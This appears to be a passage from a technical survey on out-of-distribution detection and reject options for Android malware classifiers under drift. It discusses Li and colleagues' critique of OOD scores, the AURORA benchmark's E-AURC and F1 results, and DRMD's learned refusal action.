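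In the two-class malware example, harmless apps score around 0, malicious apps score around 4, and the detector flags every app that scores above 2. In the table, a score is unusual if it is below −3 or above 7, as in the simple novelty rule described earlier.

| App | Drifted | Unusual | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless app of a new kind, score 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| Malware from a new family, score 10 | yes | yes | no |
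| Malware from a family that has moved from 4 to 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Malware from a family that has moved from 4 to 3 | yes | no | no |
| Harmless app of a familiar kind, score 2.2 | no | no | yes |
| Malware of a familiar kind, score 7.2 | no | yes | no |

None of the three sets contains another. The malware at 7.2 is unusual but has not drifted, since a few malicious apps scored above 7 from the start. The harmless app at 2.2 has not drifted either, but it is ambiguous because it is so close to the boundary that even the best classifier will often misclassify such apps.

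The novelty rule rejects the three unusual apps, only one of which is misclassified. Chow's rule with a 90% confidence threshold rejects only the ambiguous app. Neither rule rejects the malware that has moved to 1, where harmless apps are common.

### What a single input can show

Drift is a change in a distribution over time, whereas an out-of-distribution (OOD) score compares one input with the training data. For example, if malware falls from 50% to 10% of apps and nothing else changes, every app still comes from one of the two original class distributions. No individual app has drifted, but the detector's probabilities are now wrong.

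A single app is also very weak evidence of such a change. The share of harmless apps has risen only from 50% to 90%, so no score is more than 1.8 times as likely under the new mix as under the old one. But among 100 apps, about 12 would score above 2 instead of about 50, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares the two approaches on images. Most methods that score one image at a time took at most a few milliseconds but separated familiar images from shifted ones only moderately well. Methods that compare windows of images could detect a shift effectively, but only after enough images had accumulated.

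In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) consider defining a set of images as OOD if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a level the user has chosen. They regard this definition as unambiguous, but it does not apply to single images.

### New classes and altered classes

OOD research distinguishes semantic shift from covariate shift. *T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) describes semantic shift as the arrival of new classes, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of an elephant. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their members look different, as when noise corrupts a picture of a dog. Semantic shift over time is new-class drift, and covariate shift, which is defined more loosely here than in statistics, roughly matches in-class evolution.

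The same change can be covariate shift or a new class, depending on the list of labels. Tran and colleagues trained classifiers on one kind of adware, airpush, and tested them on another, startapp. If the label is "adware", this is covariate shift and a correct answer exists, but if the label is "airpush", startapp is a new class.

A classifier should normally refuse to decide under semantic shift, because every label it could choose is wrong. Under covariate shift, a classifier that generalises gives the right answer and avoids a review. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) argues that rejecting all covariate-shifted inputs is unreasonable, because models handle some of them reliably. Tran and colleagues, who also aim to generalise, found that accuracy on unfamiliar variants improved when they described what each function in an app does as well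 as which functions call which.

How far a classifier can generalise is a matter of degree. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and measured a neural network's accuracy:

| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

The table has no obvious point at which to start calling the images OOD. But if an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.3, classifying all the images is better than rejecting them all at a factor of 2, where the expected loss from classifying is 0.196, and worse at a factor of 3, where it is 0.448. With a rejection loss of 0.1, rejecting them all would become better before a factor of 2.

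An OOD score alone may not be enough to choose the appropriate response. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares the scores of several kinds of shifted images for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The detectors separated all of them well from ordinary images, but the scores for different kinds of shift overlapped heavily.

Training a network to refuse can also make it worse at generalising. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested outlier exposure in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. This method adds unrelated images to the training data and trains the network to give every class the same probability on them. It improved detection of new classes in most of their tests, but lowered accuracy on altered images of known classes by over 10%.

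### Softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores

Many OOD detectors compute their score from a network already trained as a classifier. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the predicted class and is also what Chow's rule uses. Such scores assume that a well-trained network will assign familiar inputs clearly to one class and give unfamiliar inputs similar probabilities for several classes (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*). The app with a score of 10 is a counterexample to this assumption.

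The energy score uses the raw class scores z_k before the softmax function converts them into probabilities:

E(x) = −ln Σ_k e^(z_k)

A high energy is supposed to indicate an unfamiliar input. Energy depends on the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards. For example, raw scores of 10 and 6 give the same probabilities as scores of 4 and 0, about 98% and 2%, but the energies are −10.02 and −4.02.

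Whether that level indicates familiarity depends on the network. In the malware example, network A could give every app a raw score of 0 for "harmless" and 4x − 8 for "malicious". Network B could give each class k the raw score ln[P(k) × p(x|k)]. The two networks produce identical probabilities but opposite energies:

| App's score | Probability of malware, both networks | Energy, network A | Energy, network B |
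|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | almost 100% | −8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | almost 100% | −32 | 19.6 |

The energy from network A rates the app at 10 as more familiar than typical malware, while the energy from network B rates it as much less familiar. Ordinary classifier training adjusts only the probabilities, so it does not favor network B.

The Mahalanobis score uses the network's features, the numbers e(x) that its last hidden layer computes for an input. For each class c, the detector finds the average features μ_c of the training examples. It also estimates a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. The distance to the nearest class is

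D(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

If the features are uncorrelated, D is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the variance of its feature. A difference of 3 then adds 9 to D if the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 1 if the standard deviation is 3. Unlike CADE, this method uses the classifier's own features.

Researchers usually judge these scores by the AUC described earlier, which OOD studies call the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the AUROC here is the probability that a detector ranks a random ordinary input as more familiar than a random OOD input. Another common measure, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ordinary inputs. Neither measure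 depends on how common OOD inputs are, so a detector with a good result may still raise many false alarms in real use.

### The objection of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues argue that uncertainty scores and feature scores do not measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Uncertainty scores, such as the softmax probability, measure how clearly one known label fits better than the others. Feature scores, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. An input from a new class can clearly fit one known label and have features close to those of the training data.

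This can happen because training does not push a classifier to learn features that do not help separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10, then gave it pictures of dogs. The network classified the dogs as trucks, with the same confidence as real trucks.

In another test, they trained a larger network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they added dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) makes a related point about medical images. A classifier trained only on X-rays tends to discard the information that an image is an X-ray, because that information helps to detect other kinds of image but not to diagnose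 a disease.

Networks are also often uncertain about images from the training distribution. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, show objects from several classes, so networks are uncertain which label to choose. When Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to separate these photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. Across 14 networks and three outside collections, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images also accepted an average of 66.5% of out-of-distribution images.

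To test whether better scores could solve the problem, Li and colleagues built an "oracle" for four networks trained on ImageNet. For each network and each outside collection, they trained a linear classifier on the network's features and the true labels to separate ordinary from OOD images, then tested it on held-out images. A real detector couldn't be trained this way, because it would need examples of the OOD images in advance.

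On the harder collections, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. Li and colleagues call the gap between its AUROC and 1 an irreducible error. In a later test with larger networks, this error was still above 5% for the largest network, which was trained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" is too strong, because the oracle was linear and a more flexible classifier might separate the groups better using the same features.

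The oracle experiment also showed that detectors don't use all the information in the features. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that were best for detecting a particular outside collection, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by over 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one collection made detection worse for others, so a developer could not choose them without knowing what the new inputs would look like.

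The same difficulty appears in the formula for the quantity that an ideal detector would compute. If a share π of all inputs comes from a new distribution, then by Bayes' theorem

P(new|x) = π × p(x|new) / [π × p(x|new) + (1 − π) × p(x|old)]

A perfect model of the old data gives p(x|old) but not p(x|new). In an example from Li and colleagues, old inputs follow N(0, 1) and new ones follow N(2, 1). A correct model of the old inputs treats −2 and 2 as equally unusual, even though an input at −2 is almost certainly old. Ranking inputs by how unlikely they are under this model gives an AUROC of 0.86, and ranking them from low to high gives 0.92. But if the new inputs had a mean of −2, ranking from low to high would be much worse than guessing.

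One direct remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for everything else. Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then recognised bottles and cans as out-of-distribution but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. To apply this remedy to malware, the developer of a classifier would need examples of families that nobody has written yet.

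### Evidence from a later audit

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) supports this argument, with a caveat. Across 19 test settings, a linear classifier that had seen the correct answers separated OOD from ordinary inputs with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without those answers matched it. The features therefore contained most of the necessary information, but the detectors could not identify which part of it mattered.

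An error in a test can make a detector look worse than it is. On one set of scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. Balachandran found that the test wrongly counted memos as OOD, although the network had been trained on them. Retraining the network without memos raised the AUROC to 0.911. The same error does not explain the dog test, because Li and colleagues never trained that network on dogs.

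### Rejecting likely errors instead

A common reply is that a rejection system only needs to find inputs that the classifier is likely to get wrong, whether or not those inputs are OOD. Guérin and colleagues made this argument before Li and colleagues published theirs. Guérin's team calls the set of inputs that a classifier labels correctly its scope, and argues that a monitor should reject whatever is outside it.

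To test how much the two aims differ, they simulated a perfect OOD detector, which rejected every OOD image and accepted every ordinary one. In 18 tests with new classes, its median recall for the classifier's errors was below 0.93, so it typically missed more than 7% of them, all on ordinary images. With altered images and deliberate attacks, the detector missed more errors and rejected many correct predictions.

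The 7% figure depends on how many OOD images the tests contained. If the CIFAR-10 network with 93.7% accuracy received 10,000 images, 1% of them from new classes, it would make about 624 errors on ordinary images and 100 on images from new classes. A perfect OOD detector would miss the 624 errors on ordinary images, which are 86% of the total.

The reply resolves part of the objection. An ImageNet photograph with several objects is not OOD, but an uncertain classifier may well choose a label the user would consider wrong, so rejecting the photograph can be sensible. Accepting a brightened photograph that the classifier still labels correctly is also the right decision, even though it would count as a miss in OOD detection.

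The reply does not help with the dogs. Every dog that the network called a truck was an error, and the network's confidence gave no sign of it. For new classes, finding OOD inputs and finding errors on them are the same task. The probability of an error shows why:

P(error|x) = P(new|x) × e_new + [1 − P(new|x)] × e_old

Here e_old is the chance that the classifier is wrong if x comes from the old distribution, and e_new is the chance that it is wrong if x comes from the new one. The classifier's confidence estimates only e_old. If drifted inputs are as easy to classify as old ones, that estimate is enough. If x belongs to a new class, e_new is 1. If the classifier is 97% confident but there is a 15% chance that x belongs to a new class, the probability of an error is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.03, or about 18%. With c = 0.1, the system should reject x despite the high confidence.

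A system that must handle both kinds of error therefore needs both quantities. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) proves that several formulations of the problem lead to the same class of optimal strategies, and contrasts these strategies with OOD methods that output only one score. A detector built for one task may also do badly at the other. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed for OOD detection were generally worse at predicting errors than specialised methods.

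Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, measured how much it helps to add a separate OOD score to the softmax probability. Their system accepts a prediction only if both scores pass their thresholds. They tested it on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, mixed with images from other collections. "Near" collections contain similar photographs, while "far" ones contain images such as handwritten digits and textures. They scored the system by F1, which is high here when it accepts correct predictions and rejects everything else.

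| Rule | F1, near collections | F1, far collections |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability alone | 0.674 | 0.570 |
| Softmax probability with the best second score | 0.677 | 0.592 |

The second score hardly helped with similar images, which are the better model of a new malware family that resembles old ones. Even the small gains are optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the test data, and the table reports the second score that did best on the same data. In a separate experiment, they chose the thresholds using photographs as the outside images and then tested the system on handwritten digits. F1 was 0.260 with two scores and 0.244 with the softmax probability alone. Thresholds chosen on the digits would have given 0.319 with two scores, so using the thresholds from the photographs lowered F1 by more than the second score raised it.

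*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) applies the idea of a classifier's scope to a network that guides aircraft landings. Its monitor checks whether the network's internal representation contains the features its output relies on, and discards the output if they are missing. This could catch a confident answer based on irrelevant details. But an unfamiliar input that produces the required features would still pass, as a dog with cat-like features might.

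### OOD scores on dated data

Most of these tests create a shift by combining collections, so they do not show how well OOD scores work over time. Naiknaware and Sekeh tested several detectors on CLEAR100, a collection of photographs divided into ten successive periods, with images from other collections as the OOD inputs. One detector, MCM, compares each image with the names of the known classes. With images from the COCO collection as the OOD inputs, its AUROC fell from 0.928 in the second period to 0.904 in the eighth, and its FPR95 rose from 31.1% to 39.3%.

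The decline is plausible, since known classes become harder to distinguish from new ones when their appearance changes. But MCM's FPR95 rises by exactly 8.2 percentage points with all five outside collections, and a second version of the underlying network is exactly 2 points worse in every comparison. Separate measurements would hardly ever agree so closely, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

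Naiknaware and Sekeh's own detector, T-QPM, had an AUROC of 0.967 in the early period and 0.958 in the late one. It received labelled images from each period and adjusted how it combined its scores, so this result does not apply to a fixed detector. The OOD images also came from unrelated collections, not from classes that first appeared in later years.

In *Temp-SCONE*, Naiknaware, Singh and colleagues (2025) try to make a classifier refuse new classes while still recognising altered images of known ones, using time-stamped images. They build on SCONE, which trains a network to give new classes an energy above zero and known classes an energy below a negative limit, even when their images are altered. Temp-SCONE adds a penalty when the network's confidence changes too much from one period to the next. They report higher accuracy on altered images and more reliable OOD detection than with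 SCONE. But the penalty could also suppress falls in confidence, which are among the few signs of drift that do not require labels.

Kamol and colleagues tested malware classifiers on apps from different years, but did not test OOD scores. A decision-tree ensemble trained on the file contents of apps from 2013 had an average F1 of 0.92 on apps from the same period and 0.36 on those from the most distant years. Even in those years, it gave a random malicious app a higher malware score than a random harmless one 84% of the time. Much of the malware it missed had therefore crossed the fixed decision boundary but could still be distinguished from harmless apps. A score that ranks these apps by their risk of error could still be useful even if an OOD detector flags none of them.

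## How well rejection holds up over years of drift

Barbero and colleagues tested rejection with classifiers that never changed, but a company that sends apps to analysts will normally also retrain its classifier on some of the analysts' labels. Herzog and colleagues built AURORA, a framework for testing how well rejection works in detectors updated monthly. It checks whether a detector's least certain decisions are the ones most likely to be wrong, and whether this stays true as the apps change.

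### How AURORA works

AURORA's main test uses the Hypercube apps. Each detector starts with 67,953 labelled apps from 2021 and then processes 157,012 apps from January 2022 to December 2024 in order. Every month has three steps:

1. The detector labels the month's apps and gives each label an uncertainty score.
2. The system rejects every app whose score exceeds a threshold.
3. The detector receives the true labels of the B apps it was least certain about and updates itself. B is 50, 100, 200 or 400, so at most about 13 labels a day.

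The system resets the threshold at the start of each month without using labels. It pools the uncertainty scores of the previous six months and picks the value that would have rejected B apps a month on average. For a quota of 400, this is the 2,400th largest score in the pool. The first six months of 2022 serve only to set the first threshold, which leaves 30 test months.

Herzog and colleagues tested ten classifiers, including Drebin, DeepDrebin, CADE, HCC and DRMD. They used two scores each for CADE and HCC, and added four configurations of Transcendent, which rejects labels with low credibility, for a total of 16 scores. They ran each one five times with different random seeds.

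### Measuring a ranking with E-AURC

AURORA's main measure of a score is the excess area under the risk-coverage curve (E-AURC). *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) introduced this measure. The area under the curve (AURC) is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage. E-AURC subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking of the same decisions.

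Suppose a detector labels five apps. From most to least confident, its labels are correct, wrong, correct, correct and wrong. A perfect ranking would put the three correct labels first.

| Apps accepted | Label of the last app accepted | Error rate | Error rate with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | wrong | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | right | 1/4 | 1/4 |
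| 5 | wrong | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| Average | | 0.297 | 0.130 |

The E-AURC is 0.297 − 0.130, or 0.167. AURORA multiplies it by 100, which gives 16.7.

High-confidence errors raise E-AURC the most, because the system keeps accepting them as it becomes stricter. Swapping the first two apps in the example would raise E-AURC by 0.20, while swapping the last two would raise it by only 0.05.

E-AURC also depends on the classifier's overall error rate, r. A random ranking has an expected error rate of r at every coverage, so its expected AURC is also r. Geifman and colleagues approximate the AURC of a perfect ranking as r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r). Subtracting this from r gives a random ranking an E-AURC of about −(1 − r) ln(1 − r). At an error rate of 8.1%, the median in AURORA's main test, this is 7.8 on the multiplied scale.

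### Why calibration cannot repair a ranking

Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall at a single level of coverage the selective-classification gap. If a classifier has overall accuracy a, then a perfect ranking would give it an accuracy of 1 on accepted inputs at any coverage c up to a, and a/c at higher coverage. The gap Δ(c) is this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy. In the five-app example, a is 0.6, so the ideal accuracy at 40% coverage is 1. The actual accuracy is 0.5, so the gap is 0.5. The average gap over all levels of coverage is the E-AURC.

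Calibration adjusts confidence values to match how often the classifier is right. Suppose the detector's confidence in the five labels is 0.99, 0.97, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. These values are too high for a detector with 60% accuracy, so a developer might lower them to 0.75, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.45. The order doesn't change, so the wrong label in second place still comes before two correct ones. A system that accepts three apps accepts the same three as before, and the gap stays the same at every coverage.

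Temperature scaling, which Rabanser and Papernot tested on 100 classes, divides a network's raw class scores by a constant T before the softmax function. With only two classes, such as malicious and harmless apps, it cannot change how inputs rank by confidence, because the confidence is then 1 / (1 + e^(−|z₁ − z₀|/T)), which always rises with the absolute difference between the two raw scores.

Besides averaging several networks, developers can try to improve the ranking with a second model that predicts the classifier's errors. If this model predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, the ranking can be improved further.

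Rabanser and Papernot also bound the gap by a sum of five terms, which stand for unpredictable labels, a classifier too simple for the task, errors in the ranking, chance in a finite sample, and a remainder for incomplete training and distribution shift. As printed, the version for unlimited data, which has only the first three terms, can fail. Suppose 10% of apps are malicious, the features carry no information, and a classifier calls every app malicious. At 10% coverage the gap is 0.9, but the three terms add up to 0.1. The error is in the formula for the second term, which gives zero even though this classifier is wrong on 90% of apps. The argument about calibration does not depend on the bound.

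In their experiments, the gap grew as they distorted photographs more heavily. Those distortions were one-off shifts, and AURORA studies the same question over years of natural drift.

### The best detector and the best ranking

The table gives results for 11 of the 16 scores, with 400 labels and a quota of 400 rejections a month. "Errors found" is the share of a month's errors that are among the 400 apps with the highest uncertainty. Choosing 400 apps at random would find 11.7% of the errors on average.

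| Classifier | Score used for rejection | F1, all apps | E-AURC | Errors found | F1, accepted apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | confidence | 0.435 | 5.41 | 30.6% | 0.436 |
| RAMDA | confidence | 0.415 | 6.15 | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| HCC | confidence | 0.391 | 5.36 | 27.4% | 0.258 |
| HCC | pseudo-loss | 0.391 | 7.12 | 17.2% | 0.432 |
| DeepDrebin | confidence | 0.385 | 4.53 | 30.3% | 0.311 |
| DeepDrebin | credibility (CCE) | 0.384 | 4.70 | 26.7% | 0.454 |
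| CADE | confidence | 0.383 | 7.04 | 21.4% | 0.027 |
| CADE | distance | 0.383 | 8.20 | 18.0% | 0.425 |
| Random forest | confidence | 0.378 | 4.99 | 29.6% | 0.247 |
| Drebin | credibility (CCE) | 0.322 | 5.17 | 27.2% | 0.382 |
| Drebin | distance from boundary | 0.304 | 5.18 | 29.7% | 0.231 |

HCC's pseudo-loss is high if an app lies far from known apps with the predicted label or close to known apps with the other label.

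DRMD had the highest F1 at all four budgets, but DeepDrebin always had the lowest E-AURC, either with its own confidence or with Transcendent's credibility. Among the 1% of apps it was most confident about, DRMD mislabelled 13.0%, which is more than its overall error rate. Among the most confident 10%, it mislabelled 5.5%.

This split between the best detector and the best ranking depends partly on which methods are compared. Herzog and colleagues ran only Drebin, DeepDrebin, HCC, CADE and Transcendent on three older data sets. On APIGraph and on Barbero's collection, one method led on both measures in six of eight comparisons. Even on Hypercube, DeepDrebin with credibility would lead on both at a budget of 50 among these five methods alone. A detector with a high F1 can therefore also rank its errors well, but it doesn't always do so.

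No score placed as many as a third of the errors among its 400 most uncertain apps. The overall error rate was 8.1%, so when reviewing 11.7% of the apps caught 30.6% of the errors, about one reviewed app in five was misclassified. On average, such reviews are worthwhile only if catching an error is worth the effort of about five reviews. Smaller quotas are more efficient. When reviewing 50 apps, RAMDA found 7.2% of the errors, almost five times as many as a random choice would.

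### Why rejection can lower F1

Rejection lowered F1 on accepted apps for nine of the 16 scores at a budget of 400 and for ten at each smaller budget. It raised F1 at every budget for all four Transcendent configurations, HCC's pseudo-loss and CADE's distance score.

Correctly labeled harmless apps do not affect F1, so rejection raises F1 only if it removes a larger share of the errors than of the correct detections.

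Suppose a detector checks 1,000 apps, 100 of them malicious. It catches 30, misses 70 and raises 26 false alarms, so its F1 is 0.38. It then rejects 100 apps: 15 correct detections, 21 missed malicious apps, 8 false alarms and 56 harmless apps it had labelled correctly. This removes 30% of the errors but 50% of the correct detections. The error rate falls from 9.6% on all apps to 7.4% on the accepted ones, but F1 also falls, from 0.38 to 0.31.

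Rejection may still protect users better. If analysts label all 100 rejected apps correctly, the whole system catches 51 malicious apps instead of 30, and its F1 is 0.60. Herzog and colleagues stress that F1 on accepted apps does not estimate the whole system's performance after review.

The example resembles DeepDrebin, whose average F1 fell from 0.385 to 0.311. DeepDrebin found 30.3% of its errors, which, together with the F1 averages, suggests that it also rejected roughly half of its correct detections. The same rough calculation gives only about 2% for DeepDrebin with credibility.

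Transcendent's advantage here is more likely to come from how its threshold works than from a better ranking of errors, since its E-AURC was slightly worse than DeepDrebin's. DeepDrebin applies one confidence threshold to both labels. "Malicious" verdicts are rarer, and if they are also less confident, a single threshold rejects many of them. Transcendent instead uses credibility, which compares an app only with others of its predicted class, so one credibility threshold acts like a separate confidence threshold for each class.

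On the older data sets, rejection raised DeepDrebin's F1 at every budget. On APIGraph with a quota of 400, 71% of DeepDrebin's errors were among the apps with its most uncertain predictions, and rejection raised F1 from 0.93 to 0.96.

CADE's F1 of 0.027 on accepted apps has a different cause. Many apps had identical confidence values, so no threshold could meet the quota. The system rejected 23.6% of apps on average, and in about a fifth of the monthly results it accepted fewer than 20 apps. Herzog and colleagues left those results out of the average.

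### CADE's errors close to the training data

CADE's distance score had the highest, and therefore worst, E-AURC in the main test: 8.20, no better than a random ranking would get at the median error rate. CADE treats apps far from every known group as suspicious, but its classifier's errors were concentrated among apps with low scores, which were at ordinary distances from those groups. The classifier mislabelled 16.8% of the 1% of apps that looked most familiar. The error rate among accepted apps stayed above the 8.1% median until the system accepted about 35% of all apps.

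CADE's formula helps explain this. In AURORA, the known groups are harmless apps, each malware family, and malware without a family name. CADE scores an app by its smallest deviation from any group's usual distance. A malicious app that looks like an ordinary harmless one therefore gets a low score, and the classifier is also likely to call it harmless.

This result agrees with He and colleagues' test, in which CADE's ability to find errors had fallen to chance by 2020. Neither test measures how well CADE finds new families, which is what Yang and colleagues designed it to do.

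CADE's distance score ranked errors poorly but still raised F1 on accepted apps from 0.383 to 0.425. HCC's pseudo-loss also ranked errors poorly and raised F1, so a rise in F1 does not show that a score finds errors well.

### Decline over time

The detectors behind all 16 scores lost F1 over the 30 months on Hypercube, at every budget and in every run. To measure the decline, Herzog and colleagues calculated the change per month between every pair of months and took the median, which limits the influence of any one bad month. DRMD lost 0.93 points of F1 a month (a point is 0.01). At that rate, it would lose 27 points between the first test month and the last.

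The decline is striking because the detectors kept learning from 400 labels a month. Those labels covered 7% of the apps at first and 24% at the end, as the number of apps fell from about 5,600 a month to 1,700.

The older data sets show no comparable decline at the same budget:

| Apps | Test months | F1 | Change in F1 per month, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube, 2022–2024 | 30 | 0.27 to 0.44 | −1.61 to −0.81 |
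| Barbero's collection, 2015–2018 | 35 | 0.77 to 0.90 | −0.12 to +0.01 |
| APIGraph, 2013–2018 | 65 | 0.86 to 0.93 | −0.01 to +0.08 |
| AndroZoo, 2020–2021 | 17 | 0.70 to 0.85 | +0.67 to +1.87 |

At smaller budgets, the steepest decline on Barbero's collection was 0.55 points a month. The comparison does not prove that recent malware drifts faster, because the data sets differ in how researchers collected and labelled the apps, and Herzog and colleagues trained the detectors differently on each. In Hypercube, an app counts as malicious if as few as two antivirus products flag it, so the data set includes many borderline cases that APIGraph's threshold of 15 leaves out.

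A score can get worse at separating errors from correct predictions even when detection improves. AURORA tracks each score's AUC for detecting errors, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On AndroZoo with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.81 points a month while this AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.46, so a developer who monitored only F1 would have missed the decline.

On Hypercube, the AUC declined for 13 of the 16 scores. The AUC of DeepDrebin's confidence fell from 0.72 in the first six months to 0.65 in the last six, and that of its credibility fell from 0.71 to 0.61. So although conformal evaluation improved F1 on accepted apps, it did not make the ranking more durable.

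### Keeping to a rejection quota

A rejection threshold also determines how much work analysts receive. Herzog and colleagues compared three ways to set it, each with a target of 400 rejections a month. The table gives the average number of apps rejected.

| Score | Fixed since mid-2022 | Reset from all earlier months | Reset from the last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin, confidence | 104 | 163 | 333 |
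| DeepDrebin, credibility (CCE) | 288 | 349 | 397 |
| CADE, distance | 196 | 276 | 462 |
| HCC, pseudo-loss | 1,159 | 867 | 570 |

A fixed threshold cannot keep the number of rejections steady when the number of apps changes. Even if the scores did not drift, the threshold would reject a constant share of a shrinking total. Using only the last six months of scores worked best overall because old scores drop out of the calculation.

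Even then, the workload varied from month to month. The number of apps DeepDrebin rejected each month typically missed the target by about 160. With CADE's distance score, the number was close to the target on average but typically missed it by 830, so some months would have overwhelmed a team that could review 400. A company with a firm limit would have to rank the rejected apps and review only the top of the list.

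The choice of threshold can also change which method looks best. With a fixed threshold, rejection raised the F1 of HCC with pseudo-loss by 14.6 points, more than for any other score, but the system rejected 38% of all apps. When the threshold was reset monthly, the gain shrank to 4.1 points and Transcendent performed best. A gain in F1 is therefore hard to interpret without the number of rejections.

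Real use would be harder than this simulation, in which every label is correct and arrives immediately. Drift detectors can themselves be attacked, as Yang, Lie and Papernot show in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*.

### Learning when to refuse

All the scores above come from a classifier or a separate detector, and the system adds a threshold afterwards. DRMD, by McFadden and colleagues, can instead learn refusal as a third action alongside "malicious" and "harmless". For each training app, it chooses one action and receives a reward.

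A correct label earns w and a wrong one loses w. The weight w is ten times as large for malware and grows with the app's date. The reward for refusing depends on the label that DRMD would otherwise have chosen. If that label was wrong, refusal earns 0.1w. If it was right, refusal loses 10w. A fixed cost of 0, 0.1 or 1 comes on top. For apps dated six months after the start of the training data, the rewards before this cost are:

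| Action | Malicious app | Harmless app |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | +30 | +3 |
| Wrong label | −30 | −3 |
| Refusal instead of a wrong label | +3 | +0.3 |
| Refusal instead of a correct label | −300 | −30 |

Unlike Chow's rule, these rewards never make refusal the best choice. If the label DRMD favours is wrong, the opposite label earns ten times as much as refusing. If it is right, the opposite label loses only a tenth as much as refusing. A perfectly trained DRMD would therefore never refuse. In practice it rejected dozens or hundreds of apps a month, probably because its training was imperfect and refusing is better than a wrong label it has not learned to correct.

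When all the detectors could reject apps, DRMD beat the best standard classifier by an average of 14.49 AUT points. The advantage varied widely across test settings, with a standard deviation of 12.86 points.

In the 12 settings where DRMD learned to refuse, its advantage over the standard classifiers ranged from −2.3 to +42.7 points. Each month, the standard classifiers rejected their least certain apps, as many as DRMD did on average. The table shows the four settings with a refusal cost of 0.1.

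| Apps | Features | DRMD, no rejection | DRMD, with refusal | Best standard classifier, no rejection | Best standard classifier, with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | Drebin | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 2014–2018 | Ramda | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 2021–2023 | Drebin | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2021–2023 | Ramda | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

Refusal improved DRMD's own AUT by 3 to 9 points. DRMD's largest advantages over the standard classifiers arose mainly because rejection made those classifiers worse. With Ramda's features on recent apps, rejection lowered the best AUT among the standard classifiers from 0.34 to 0.11, the same effect that lowered F1 for most scores in AURORA. Separate thresholds for each class might have prevented some of this fall, so part of DRMD's advantage may come from the weak rejection method used with the standard classifiers.

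The average of 14.49 is therefore a poor forecast for any particular detector. With Drebin's features on recent apps, the advantage ranged from −2.3 to +3.0 points, depending on the penalty for refusing. Each setting was run only once, so differences of that size could be chance. AURORA does not resolve this uncertainty, because Herzog and colleagues switched off DRMD's refusal action and tested only its confidence.
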